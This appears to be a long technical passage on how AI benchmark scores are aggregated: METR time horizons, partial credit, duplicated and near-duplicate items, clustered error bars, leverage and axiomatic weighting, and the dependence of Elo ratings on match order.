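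A slope of 1 is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a sixfold gap, the slope would be 0.77 and the halves would give 0.40.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model without this discrepancy. In it, an agent has the same chance of fatally going wrong in each minute of human working time, so the success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

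$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. If it is one hour, a 30-minute task has a success rate of $2^{-1/2} = 0.71$, and the chance of completing two such tasks independently is 0.50. Among curves that fall steadily from 1, only exponential ones satisfy $p(s+t) = p(s)\,p(t)$ for all lengths. The exponential model is therefore the only one in which a task's average success rate equals the product of the rates for its independent parts, however the task is cut.

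The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits METR's data only roughly. It predicts an 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the measured gap is four to six times. Ord later gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the failure rate probably declines within a task. If so, agents would do better than the model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

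Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate $\lambda$, so that some tasks are much more treacherous than others of the same length. As tasks get longer, the treacherous ones soon contribute almost no successes, and the average success rate then falls more slowly because the remaining successes come from safer tasks. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$, the average is

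$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-\lambda h}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t/h},$$

which is exactly METR's curve with a slope of 1. Zhao proves that some mixture of constant rates produces the curve for any slope up to 1. Failure rates that rise within each task can also produce it, so the curve alone can't tell us which is true.

This mixture also removes the discrepancy between 0.50 and 0.44. If both halves of a task share its failure rate, the average chance of completing both is 0.50, the same as for the whole task. The figure of 0.44 came from multiplying the average success rates of the two halves, which treats their outcomes as independent even though a task with a high failure rate has that rate in both halves. A correlation of 0.25 between the outcomes is enough to raise the figure from 0.44 to 0.50.

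There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports on a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs in METR's data, which found that the runs in a set either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets. Independent runs would have done so in about 60%, so independence is a bad assumption for a typical task.

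A second assumption is that a piece of work is as hard on its own as it is inside a longer task. This is harder to check, because METR observes each task at only one length. Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 steps and 48 steps, and the shorter version was the first half of the longer one. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 runs when 24 more steps followed.

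Three more comparisons, with fresh chains or different sampling settings, gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 15.5 in the first. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points. In one experiment, there was hardly any gap over the first 18 steps, and nearly all of it appeared in the last six steps before the shorter task would have ended. When Zhao separated the possible causes, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

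Cutting these chains in half made the work easier, so the halves and the whole don't test quite the same thing, and a sound metric may score them differently. The chains are artificial and the models small, so a software project might behave differently. Still, the result explains why bits per byte easily meets the invariance requirement and agent tasks don't. The chain rule holds for tasks too, since the chance of finishing equals the chance of finishing the first half times the chance of finishing the second half given the first. But a language model predicts each token from all the earlier text, whereas an agent given the second half as a separate task starts without the first half's clutter or mistakes.

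METR's definition of a task excludes the clearest cases. A task should be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But real work doesn't always come in such units. Kwa and colleagues tested three models on issues from METR's own software repository, and divided one issue because it contained two entirely separate jobs. The maintainers needed 235 minutes for one job and 5 minutes for the other. All three models failed the long job in every attempt. On the short one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.0, o1 averaged 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0. If the issue had been left whole and counted only when both jobs were done, all three models would have scored 0. With the issue divided, Claude averages 0.5 if the jobs are weighted equally and 0.02 if they are weighted by the maintainers'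 time.

### How firm the horizons are

In March 2026 METR estimated how much various choices affect its results. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon at about 12 hours, was especially sensitive to these choices because the suite has few tasks that long.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Drop the family weights | less than 10% |
| Drop the 66 shortest tasks | less than 10% |
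| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Fit a different success curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in the human times | roughly 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |
| Use only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Draw different tasks | often a factor of two in either direction |

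The logistic fit can also lower a model's time horizon when the model does better on short tasks. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Cutting long tasks into many short ones could therefore change the horizon by changing the slope, even if the weights added up correctly.

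Changing the tasks has had larger effects than changing the weights. When METR moved from version 1.0, with 170 tasks, to version 1.1, with 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the best models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

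*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most pointed criticism. In 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, and version 1.0 of the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Many of these tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and the suite's public documentation describes the topics. A developer could buy training data on just these topics, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably raise its model's horizon. Developers might also do this unintentionally, since they want to sell models that are good at such work. The post adds that a model's overall accuracy is enough to reproduce the exponential trend, so the horizon looks like accuracy on another scale.

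A METR employee replied in the comments that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because other curves also produce it. It arises because the tasks' lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise roughly linearly with time. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number of tasks was one of the main reasons for caution. In a longer reply for METR, a main author pointed to the published error bars. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but still defended the long-run growth rate of one doubling every six to seven months.

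Later work mostly supports the view that the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time isn't affected by an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, but it can be affected by one that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error of this second kind, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

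Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, replacing a typical 30-minute task with ten typical 3-minute tasks would produce ten items, each nearly as hard for AI as the original.

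METR has since changed the suite again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should help with the shortage of long tasks, but the figures in the table above don't carry over to the new suite.

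### Partial credit

A benchmark for multi-step tasks can give credit only for fully correct tasks or for each correct step. Suppose every task has five steps. Model P completes all five on half of the tasks and none on the others, while model Q completes the first four steps of every task and fails the fifth. All-or-nothing scoring gives P 0.5 and Q 0, while partial credit gives P 0.5 and Q 0.8.

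Only partial credit can satisfy splitting invariance, because it scores a task as the mean of the scores of its parts. But this favors partial credit only if the parts have value separately. For example, four correct answers on a five-question worksheet have value even if the fifth is wrong. But an agent that cancels a customer's old flight and then fails to book the new one has made matters worse, so the benchmark should also test whether the agent completes both steps.

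All-or-nothing scores also exaggerate steady progress on long tasks. If a task has 50 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 8% to 61%. Models below a certain level of ability all score 0, so these scores can't be used to compare them.

With partial credit, an agent's score can depend on how the task is divided and how the steps are weighted. Suppose a task consists of setting up some software and fixing a difficult bug, with half a mark for each. An agent that completes only the set-up gets 0.5. If the benchmark's editor divides the set-up into four steps and gives all five steps equal weight, the same agent gets 0.8, and developers can gain more by training for the easy steps. Keeping the four steps' combined weight at one half prevents this, but someone still has to decide that the set-up is worth half the task.

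Some of METR's tasks produce continuous scores, which METR turns into successes and failures with a threshold based on human performance. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates the model's ability, because on most tasks averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance in half of the attempts. It probably also exaggerates the growth rate, since longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores. But continuous scores provide more information about the eight-hour research tasks, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the threshold only 4% of the time.

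Kwa and colleagues graded solutions to issues from their own repository with a kind of partial credit that doesn't require counting steps. Maintainers gave a solution 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. This score depends on how much work remains for the user, so dividing the instructions into more steps can't raise it. However, the method requires expert graders. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, and cheaper outside contractors were no real alternative because their scores correlated with one another at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

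## Repeated and near-identical test items

A metric is invariant to copied items if adding an exact copy of a benchmark item leaves the scores, or at least the ranking, unchanged. The copy adds an item but no new content. This differs from dividing a question, which spreads the same content over more items.

The mean fails this requirement, as the second copy of item 4 in the invented matrix showed. *Spectral Ratings* (Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, a game with three unrelated prompts. A generalist scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on them, and a specialist scores 0, 0 and 1.

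| Copies of the third prompt added | Generalist's mean | Specialist's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.567 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.600 |

A single copy reverses the order. More generally, suppose model A leads model B by an average of $D$ over $N$ items, and B beats A by $g$ on one of them. A's total lead is $ND$, and each copy of that item reduces it by $g$, so B goes ahead when the number of copies $M$ satisfies

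$$M > \frac{ND}{g}.$$

In the game this gives 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If A leads B by 0.1 percentage points on a test with 14,042 questions, adding 15 copies of a question that B answers correctly and A doesn't would put B ahead.

A program can easily find and delete exact copies by comparing the texts. Near-copies are harder to remove because someone has to decide how similar two questions may be before one is deleted.

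### Crowding in real benchmarks

Kaisers and colleagues searched for repeated and near-identical questions among the 14,042 MMLU questions for which the public evaluation suite HELM has results. They found 106 questions that appear twice. Of these, 78 are in both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine", and the other 28 repeat within a subject.

These exact copies hardly affect the scores. Deleting the second copies changes a model's mean accuracy by 0.75% of the difference between its accuracy on the repeated questions and on all distinct questions. If that difference is 10 percentage points, the mean changes by less than 0.1 points.

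To find near-copies, Kaisers and colleagues used a language model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. They measured the angle between each question and its nearest neighbour. When the angles are sorted by size, most lie close to a straight line, but the smallest fall well below it. This gave a cut-off of 27.4 degrees, which marked 740 questions, or 5.3% of the total, including the exact copies.

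Some of these pairs are not really copies. At 1.1 degrees, the two versions of a physics question differ by one stray space. But at 11.2 degrees, one question asks which of four countries emitted the most carbon dioxide in 2017, and the other asks which emitted the most per person. The answers are Russia and Canada, so a model can easily get one right and the other wrong. A pair at 22.7 degrees asks about price ceilings and price floors, and a pair at 24.8 degrees asks two different questions about the same historical letter.

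Differently worded items can also be redundant if models do equally well on them. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures text redundancy and ranking redundancy separately and finds a lot of both in many benchmarks. Whole benchmarks can overlap in the same way. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six scores on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard carry only about 1.7 independent signals across 4,576 models, and leaving out MMLU-Pro changes the estimate by less than 0.02. This small change doesn't show that MMLU-Pro duplicates the content of the other five tests, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better on everything, so scores would be correlated even if the tests had no content in common.

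### Crowded topics

A benchmark without near-copies can still have far more questions on one topic than on others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, checked 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for this imbalance, using 36 models from five families. For each model, they sorted the questions into 2 to 20 groups, putting together those for which the model predicts similar answers. They calculated a number they call Harmony from the size of each group and the model's accuracy on it.

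Let $w_i$ be group $i$'s share of the questions, $a_i$ the model's accuracy on the group, $\mu$ its overall accuracy, and $b$ a scale set by the typical spread of the accuracies. With $k$ groups, Harmony is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

where the $p_i$ add up to 1. It equals 1 when all groups have the same size and the model is equally accurate on each. Uneven sizes alone can lower it. If three groups contain 80%, 10% and 10% of the questions and the model is equally accurate on all three, Harmony is only 0.58, although no reweighting of the groups could change the model's score.

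The clearest case of crowding is ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Biology questions dominate the set, while geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science are underrepresented, so a model that is good mainly at biology can appear to be good at science in general.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then deleted overly similar questions from each benchmark. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but often changed significantly on those with low Harmony. The design contributed to this difference, because their formula removes more questions from benchmarks with lower Harmony, about 7% at a Harmony of 0.9 and 24% at 0.5.

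Accuracy can also change without changing the ranking. Uzunoğlu and colleagues list the accuracies of five Qwen3 models on seven groups of questions in MMLU's college physics test. Giving each group the same weight would leave the five models in the same order, as it would for the three groups in college biology. Equal weights would also add noise, because the physics group on electromagnetism has only six questions and would determine a seventh of the score.

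### Error bars that are too small

Copies also make a score look more precise than it is. Duplicating every question doubles the number of items but doesn't change the mean or standard deviation, so the usual standard error shrinks by 29% without any new evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adopts the sample reading of a benchmark. Many benchmarks draw their questions in groups, though. Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and the maths test MGSM has 250 problems in ten languages each. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

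$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \ne j \text{ in } c}(s_i-\bar{s})(s_j-\bar{s})$$

Here $SE$ is the usual standard error, $n$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean score. The sum covers all pairs of questions in the same cluster $c$, and it is positive if a model tends to get those questions right or wrong together. If every question has one exact copy, the added term equals $SE^2$, which cancels the false gain in precision.

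The correction can be large. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
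| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, relates this loss to the correlation within clusters. If each cluster has $m$ members whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of $1+\rho(m-1)$. For MGSM, this implies a correlation of about 0.28 between results on the same problem in two languages. Translations are therefore far from exact copies, but with ten versions of each problem, this correlation still reduces the effective sample size by more than half.

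Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests these standard errors on simulated data, finds that they fail on small benchmarks, and recommends a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. For larger benchmarks, the Python library *evalci* (2026) estimates the error by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to comparisons of more than two models.

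These methods correct the error bar but do not change the mean, so the specialist would still lead by 0.05 in the game with one copied prompt. The methods also require knowing the clusters in advance, which is easy for questions about a shared passage but not for near-copies that two editors wrote independently.

### Weighting items by leverage

Kaisers and colleagues change the score itself. They scale each question's embedding to length 1, which gives a vector $v_i$ with $d$ numbers, and combine the vectors into a matrix that records how crowded each direction is:

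$$C_\gamma = \sum_i v_i v_i^{T} + \gamma I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a constant, the regularisation parameter. A model that scores $r_i$ on question $i$ then gets the rating

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i r_i, \qquad h_i = v_i^{T} C_\gamma^{-1} v_i.$$

Statisticians call $h_i$ the leverage of a data point. A question's leverage is high when few other questions share its direction and low when many do. In the game, the three prompts have perpendicular directions. If $\gamma = 0$ and a prompt appears $m$ times, each copy has a leverage of $1/m$, so together the copies count as one prompt.

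In a real benchmark, setting $\gamma$ to zero can give too much weight to questions in nearly empty directions. MMLU's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a question alone in its direction could count about 18 times as much as the average question. If that question is unusual because it is badly written, the error gets the extra weight too. A larger $\gamma$ makes the weights more equal, and a very large one restores the ranking by mean.

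The drawback is that copies then regain some influence. A prompt that appears $m$ times in a direction of its own has total leverage $m/(m+\gamma)$, which rises with $m$ unless $\gamma$ is zero. The table gives the generalist's score first and the specialist's second.

| Rule | No copies | One copy of the third prompt | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.567, 0.333 | 0.450, 0.500 | 0.100, 1.000 |
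| Spectral rating, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.567, 0.333 | 0.567, 0.333 | 0.567, 0.333 |
| Spectral rating, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.283, 0.167 | 0.289, 0.222 | 0.300, 0.333 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the specialist takes the lead once the third prompt appears nine times. The rating therefore lacks ranking invariance when $\gamma$ is positive, but the influence of copies has a limit. Kaisers and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies of one question grows, a model's rating approaches

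$$\lambda_{\text{original}} + \frac{1}{d}(r - q),$$

where $r$ is the model's score on the copied question and $q$ is an estimate of its performance in that direction from the original data. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the rating can change by at most $1/d$. This is a third in the game, which is enough to reverse the order, but only 0.13 percentage points with 768 dimensions. The limit applies to each copied question separately, so copying many different questions could still have a larger effect.

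Whether a given $\gamma$ is large depends on the number of questions per dimension. The game has one question per dimension, so a single copy could reverse the ranking at $\gamma = 10$. MMLU has about 18, so the same $\gamma$ has a much smaller effect.

Near-copies can eventually defeat the method, because their small differences spread them over other directions. Kaisers and colleagues simulated this with 100 questions in 64 dimensions, adding near-copies of one question, each about 4 to 5 degrees from it. A specialist in that question overtook a generalist after about 100 near-copies on the mean and about 10,000 on the spectral rating.

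On the real MMLU data, the new weights had little effect. Kaisers and colleagues counted how many of the 2,850 pairs of the 76 models change order between two rankings.

| Rankings compared | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|
| Mean over questions and spectral rating ($\gamma = 10$) | 21 |
| Mean over questions and mean over subjects | 55 |
| Mean over subjects and spectral rating ($\gamma = 10$) | 36 |
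| Spectral ratings with $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 10$ | 1 |

On MMLU, the spectral rating puts the top models in the same order as the mean over questions (the micro-average), while the mean over subjects (the macro-average) changes the rank of all but two. The choice between micro-average and macro-average therefore matters more here than the correction for crowding. The spectral rating's agreement with the micro-average is reassuring about MMLU, but it is a weak test of the method because the benchmark has few near-copies to correct for.

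The weights depend only on the questions, so an evaluator can calculate them once and use them for every later model. Adding a model to the list can't change the other models' scores.

### Weights from axioms

Berriaud and Wattenhofer start from the properties that task weights should have, then look for a function that satisfies them. They treat each task as a point in space, with similar tasks close together. The function should give every point a positive weight, and the weights should add up to 1. Points in symmetrical positions should have equal weights, and near-copies should have nearly equal weights.

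Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that treating near-copies equally conflicts with full continuity under added copies, another requirement that seems natural. Full continuity requires that when several near-copies replace a task, their combined weight stays close to the weight of the original task.

Two tasks have a weight of 1/2 each by symmetry. If three near-copies, U, V and W, replace one of them, the three must share a weight of about 1/2. If they form a tiny equilateral triangle and are equally far from the other task, each gets about 1/6 by symmetry.

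Suppose instead that V and W are much closer to each other than to U. By continuity, we can treat V and W as one task at first. That task and U are symmetrical, so each gets about 1/4. V and W then split their 1/4 equally, so each gets about 1/8.

| Position of the three near-copies | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| V and W much closer together | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

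These are limits as the whole group shrinks towards a single point. However small the group becomes, U can have twice the weight of V, even though the two are almost identical. The two arrangements also become arbitrarily close, so a trivial edit to one task could change its weight from 1/6 to 1/4.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep equal treatment and weaken continuity. If the number of tasks stays fixed, small changes to the tasks must have only small effects on the weights. Adding a near-copy of a task must hardly affect the weights of tasks beyond a certain distance from it, but nearby tasks may lose weight. If two nearby tasks U and V have weight 1/4 each, adding a copy of V can leave all three with about 1/6.

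Their formula draws a ball of radius $r$ around each task. It divides the volume covered by the balls among the tasks, splitting any overlap equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its fraction of the total volume covered. An exact copy of a task adds no new volume, so it only gets a share of the volume already inside the original's ball.

Applied to the game, with the prompts as points on a line and $r = 1$, the formula shows how near-copies gradually become separate items. The three original balls are far apart and each have a length of 2. A near-copy at distance $\varepsilon$ from the third prompt, with $\varepsilon$ below 2, extends that prompt's region to $2+\varepsilon$. The generalist's score is then

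$$\frac{2(0.8)+2(0.8)+(2+\varepsilon)(0.1)}{6+\varepsilon},$$

and the specialist's is $(2+\varepsilon)/(6+\varepsilon)$. The generalist stays ahead until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.56. At a distance of 2 the balls no longer overlap, and the near-copy counts as a full item. The choice of radius therefore determines which items count as copies.

The radius also has to suit the number of dimensions. Two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share 95% of their volume in one dimension but only about 17% in 768 dimensions. With embeddings as long as those for MMLU, a radius that looks large might therefore correct for very few near-copies.

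The weights probably can't be calculated exactly for large sets, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them from random points. The number of points needed per task doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. For MMLU's 57 subjects, their basic guarantee requires about 126 million points per subject to get every weight within 0.01 with 95% confidence. An error of 0.01 would still be large, since the average weight would be only 0.018. Fewer points may suffice in practice, but the method is better suited to weighting a few dozen tasks than thousands of questions. Leverage takes much less computation because it requires inverting only one matrix with 768 rows.

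### Choosing a measure of similarity

Both repairs need a measure of similarity, and the axioms don't supply one. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice to the benchmark's builders. Kaisers and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings inherit the embedding's faults. If the embedding places a question about price ceilings close to one about price floors, both questions lose weight, even if models find one much harder than the other.

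Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested how well various measures identify questions that require the same knowledge. They built 255 sets, each with a reference question, two paraphrases of it, and two distractors that use similar words but have different answers.

| Measure of similarity | Paraphrases identified | Distractors mistaken for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs of adjacent words | 4.5% | 53.7% |
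| BERTScore (compares words in context) | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| Embeddings from gte-Qwen2 | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| Embeddings from MiniLM | 54.1% | 21.1% |
| Predictive similarity | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Predictive similarity, the paper's own measure, compares the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. The test suits this measure well because only the paraphrases share an answer with the reference question. The measure also depends on the model, so two models can group the same questions differently. This is useful for examining one model's strengths, but a leaderboard needs the same question weights for every model.

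The large gap between the two embeddings is more worrying for the repairs. Both are ordinary tools that an evaluator might choose, yet one found twice as many paraphrases as the other. (The test didn't include Gecko, the embedding that Kaisers and colleagues used.) Someone who wants a skill to count for more could also reword copies of its test items until the chosen embedding no longer matches them.

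### When repetition should count

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) reject invariance to copied tasks. Their framework treats tasks as voters, and they want users to decide how much each task matters. They argue that a rule that ignores copies cannot give important tasks more weight. They mainly criticize Nash averaging, which sets the weights automatically and used only two of the eight tasks in their test on AgentBench, a benchmark for language models as agents.

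The objection is right for a benchmark that samples real use. If three of five requests in a company's logs were the third prompt in the game, the specialist would succeed on 60% of requests and the generalist on 38%, but the spectral rating with $\gamma = 0$ would still score the generalist higher, at 0.567 to 0.333. Kaisers and colleagues nevertheless recommend their method for benchmarks built from messy sources such as logs and user queries.

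For a list of skills, the objection is weaker, because repetition isn't the only way to express importance. The fixed weights that solved the problem of divided tasks also work here. With weights of 1, 1 and 3 for the three prompts, the generalist scores 0.38 and the specialist 0.60, the same as if the third prompt appeared three times. If someone then accidentally duplicates the third prompt, the two copies share the weight of 3 and the scores stay the same. When $\gamma = 0$, leverage can be weighted in the same way, by multiplying each item's leverage by the importance of its skill.

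Explicit weights also let an editor add 50 questions to measure a minor skill more accurately without making that skill count for more, as it would under a plain mean. Berriaud and Wattenhofer present this separation of accuracy from weight as a main benefit of their approach, since a benchmark can then grow without each new task distorting the total.

Lanctot and colleagues are therefore right that users need control over the weights, but this is an argument against rules that give users no such control. A rule can ignore copies and still let users set weights. MMLU is a collection of exam questions rather than a log of requests, so the fact that 78 questions appear in two medical subjects is no evidence that people need those answers twice as often.

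## Order and wording

Order invariance requires that a score or ranking stay the same when its input is reordered. Shuffling the pages of an exam, for example, shouldn't change who comes top, because the questions are the same. The input can be the matches on a leaderboard built from head-to-head votes, the items on an ordinary test, or the answer options within a multiple-choice item.

An average score is the same whatever order the items are scored in, so it meets the order requirement. Item order can still affect the results if a model answers many items in one conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the prompt. Ratings that are updated after every match violate the requirement because they depend on the order of the matches.

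### The order of matches

After each match, the Elo system changes a player's rating from $R$ to

$$R' = R + K(S - E),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected result, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose $K = 32$ and models A and B both start at 1400.

| A's results | A after match 1 | A's expected result in match 2 | A at the end | B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
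| Win, then loss | 1416 | 0.546 | 1398.5 | 1401.5 |
| Loss, then win | 1384 | 0.454 | 1401.5 | 1398.5 |

Each model wins once and loses once in both cases, but the winner of the second match ends about 3 points ahead. When A wins first, its expected result rises, so it loses more points in the second match than it gained in the first.

Match order continues to affect the ratings however many matches are played. When two models are about equal, each further match between them shrinks the effect of earlier results on the rating gap by about 9%, so a result loses half its effect after seven more matches. If A's true win rate against B is 55%, A's rating should be 35 points higher than B's, but by a rough calculation the gap keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 75 points. The weaker model would therefore finish ahead in roughly a third of possible orders.

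Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled the order of the results up to 10,000 times, resetting both ratings to 1400 each time. With a win probability of 0.6 the ratings were stable, but near 0.5 a single order could put the wrong model ahead. They tried values of $K$ from 1 to 64 and found that large values made this worse. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders, which mostly solved the problem.

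Human votes on 400 prompts showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of comparisons and stayed ahead under every setting. Votes between two Dolly models split 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile when calculated from a single ordering of the votes.

Averaging over orders doesn't remove the influence of the starting rating, though. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. A should have been about 7 points above B. With $K = 1$, A averaged 1434 and B averaged 1454 over 100 orders, probably because A's rating rose too slowly from 1400. With $K = 16$, the averages were 1460 and 1453.

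A Bradley–Terry fit to all the matches avoids both problems. Its strengths $s$ maximise

$$\log L = \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \log \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$. Only these counts enter the formula, so the order of the matches can't matter. One win and one loss give two models equal strengths either way. *am-ELO* (2025) proposes such a fit as a replacement for step-by-step updates.

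LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced this change for the best-known arena leaderboard. According to the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), the leaderboard's own demonstration had shown that replaying the matches in reverse produced substantial shifts. However, *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) still uses step-by-step updates, with $K = 32$, to rank 229 acts from about 15 comparisons each.

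### When recent matches should count more

A chess player's games from last month are better evidence of current strength than games from ten years ago, so a chess rating should gradually discount old results. The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that strengths never change. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, defends this assumption for language models on the grounds that their weights stay fixed unless someone trains them further.

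A single name on a leaderboard may cover more than one version of a model, though. If a developer changes a model, the evaluator can list the new version separately or discard the older votes. In July 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the scores of claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards would use only votes from July 1 onwards. It gave no reason, but a cutoff like this can keep votes on different versions apart.

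Like Elo, Bradley–Terry assumes that only the rating gap affects the odds. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested this on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 models. They gave the fitted model extra information that shouldn't improve its predictions if Bradley–Terry is right. The predictions improved in all eight datasets, although for the Arena votes the test rejected the model only after they tried a second kind of extra information.

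The failure seems to have little effect on predictions of Arena votes. Elo's average log loss was 0.6607, and four alternatives, two of them much more flexible, scored between 0.6602 and 0.6619. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693. Tang and colleagues explain that a simple model makes up for wrong assumptions by learning faster from sparse data.

If every pair of players is equally likely to meet, Elo with unlimited data and small steps ranks players by their average win rate. If some pairs meet more often than others, Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when a consistent order exists. A Bradley–Terry fit can make the same error, because Elo with very small steps converges to it.

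### Changes in the rule and changes in the model

Let $q$ be the questions as the evaluator presents them, $m(q)$ the resulting score matrix, and $f$ the aggregation rule. If $T$ reorders or rewords the questions, we want

$$f(m(Tq)) = f(m(q)).$$

If a model answers a reworded question $Tq$ differently from the original $q$, then $m(Tq)$ differs from $m(q)$, and even a perfectly invariant scoring rule has different inputs. Elo's dependence on match order is a different problem, because the ratings change while the votes stay the same. An evaluator can find and fix that kind of fault by recalculating from stored results, but has to run the model again to test how it responds to new wording.

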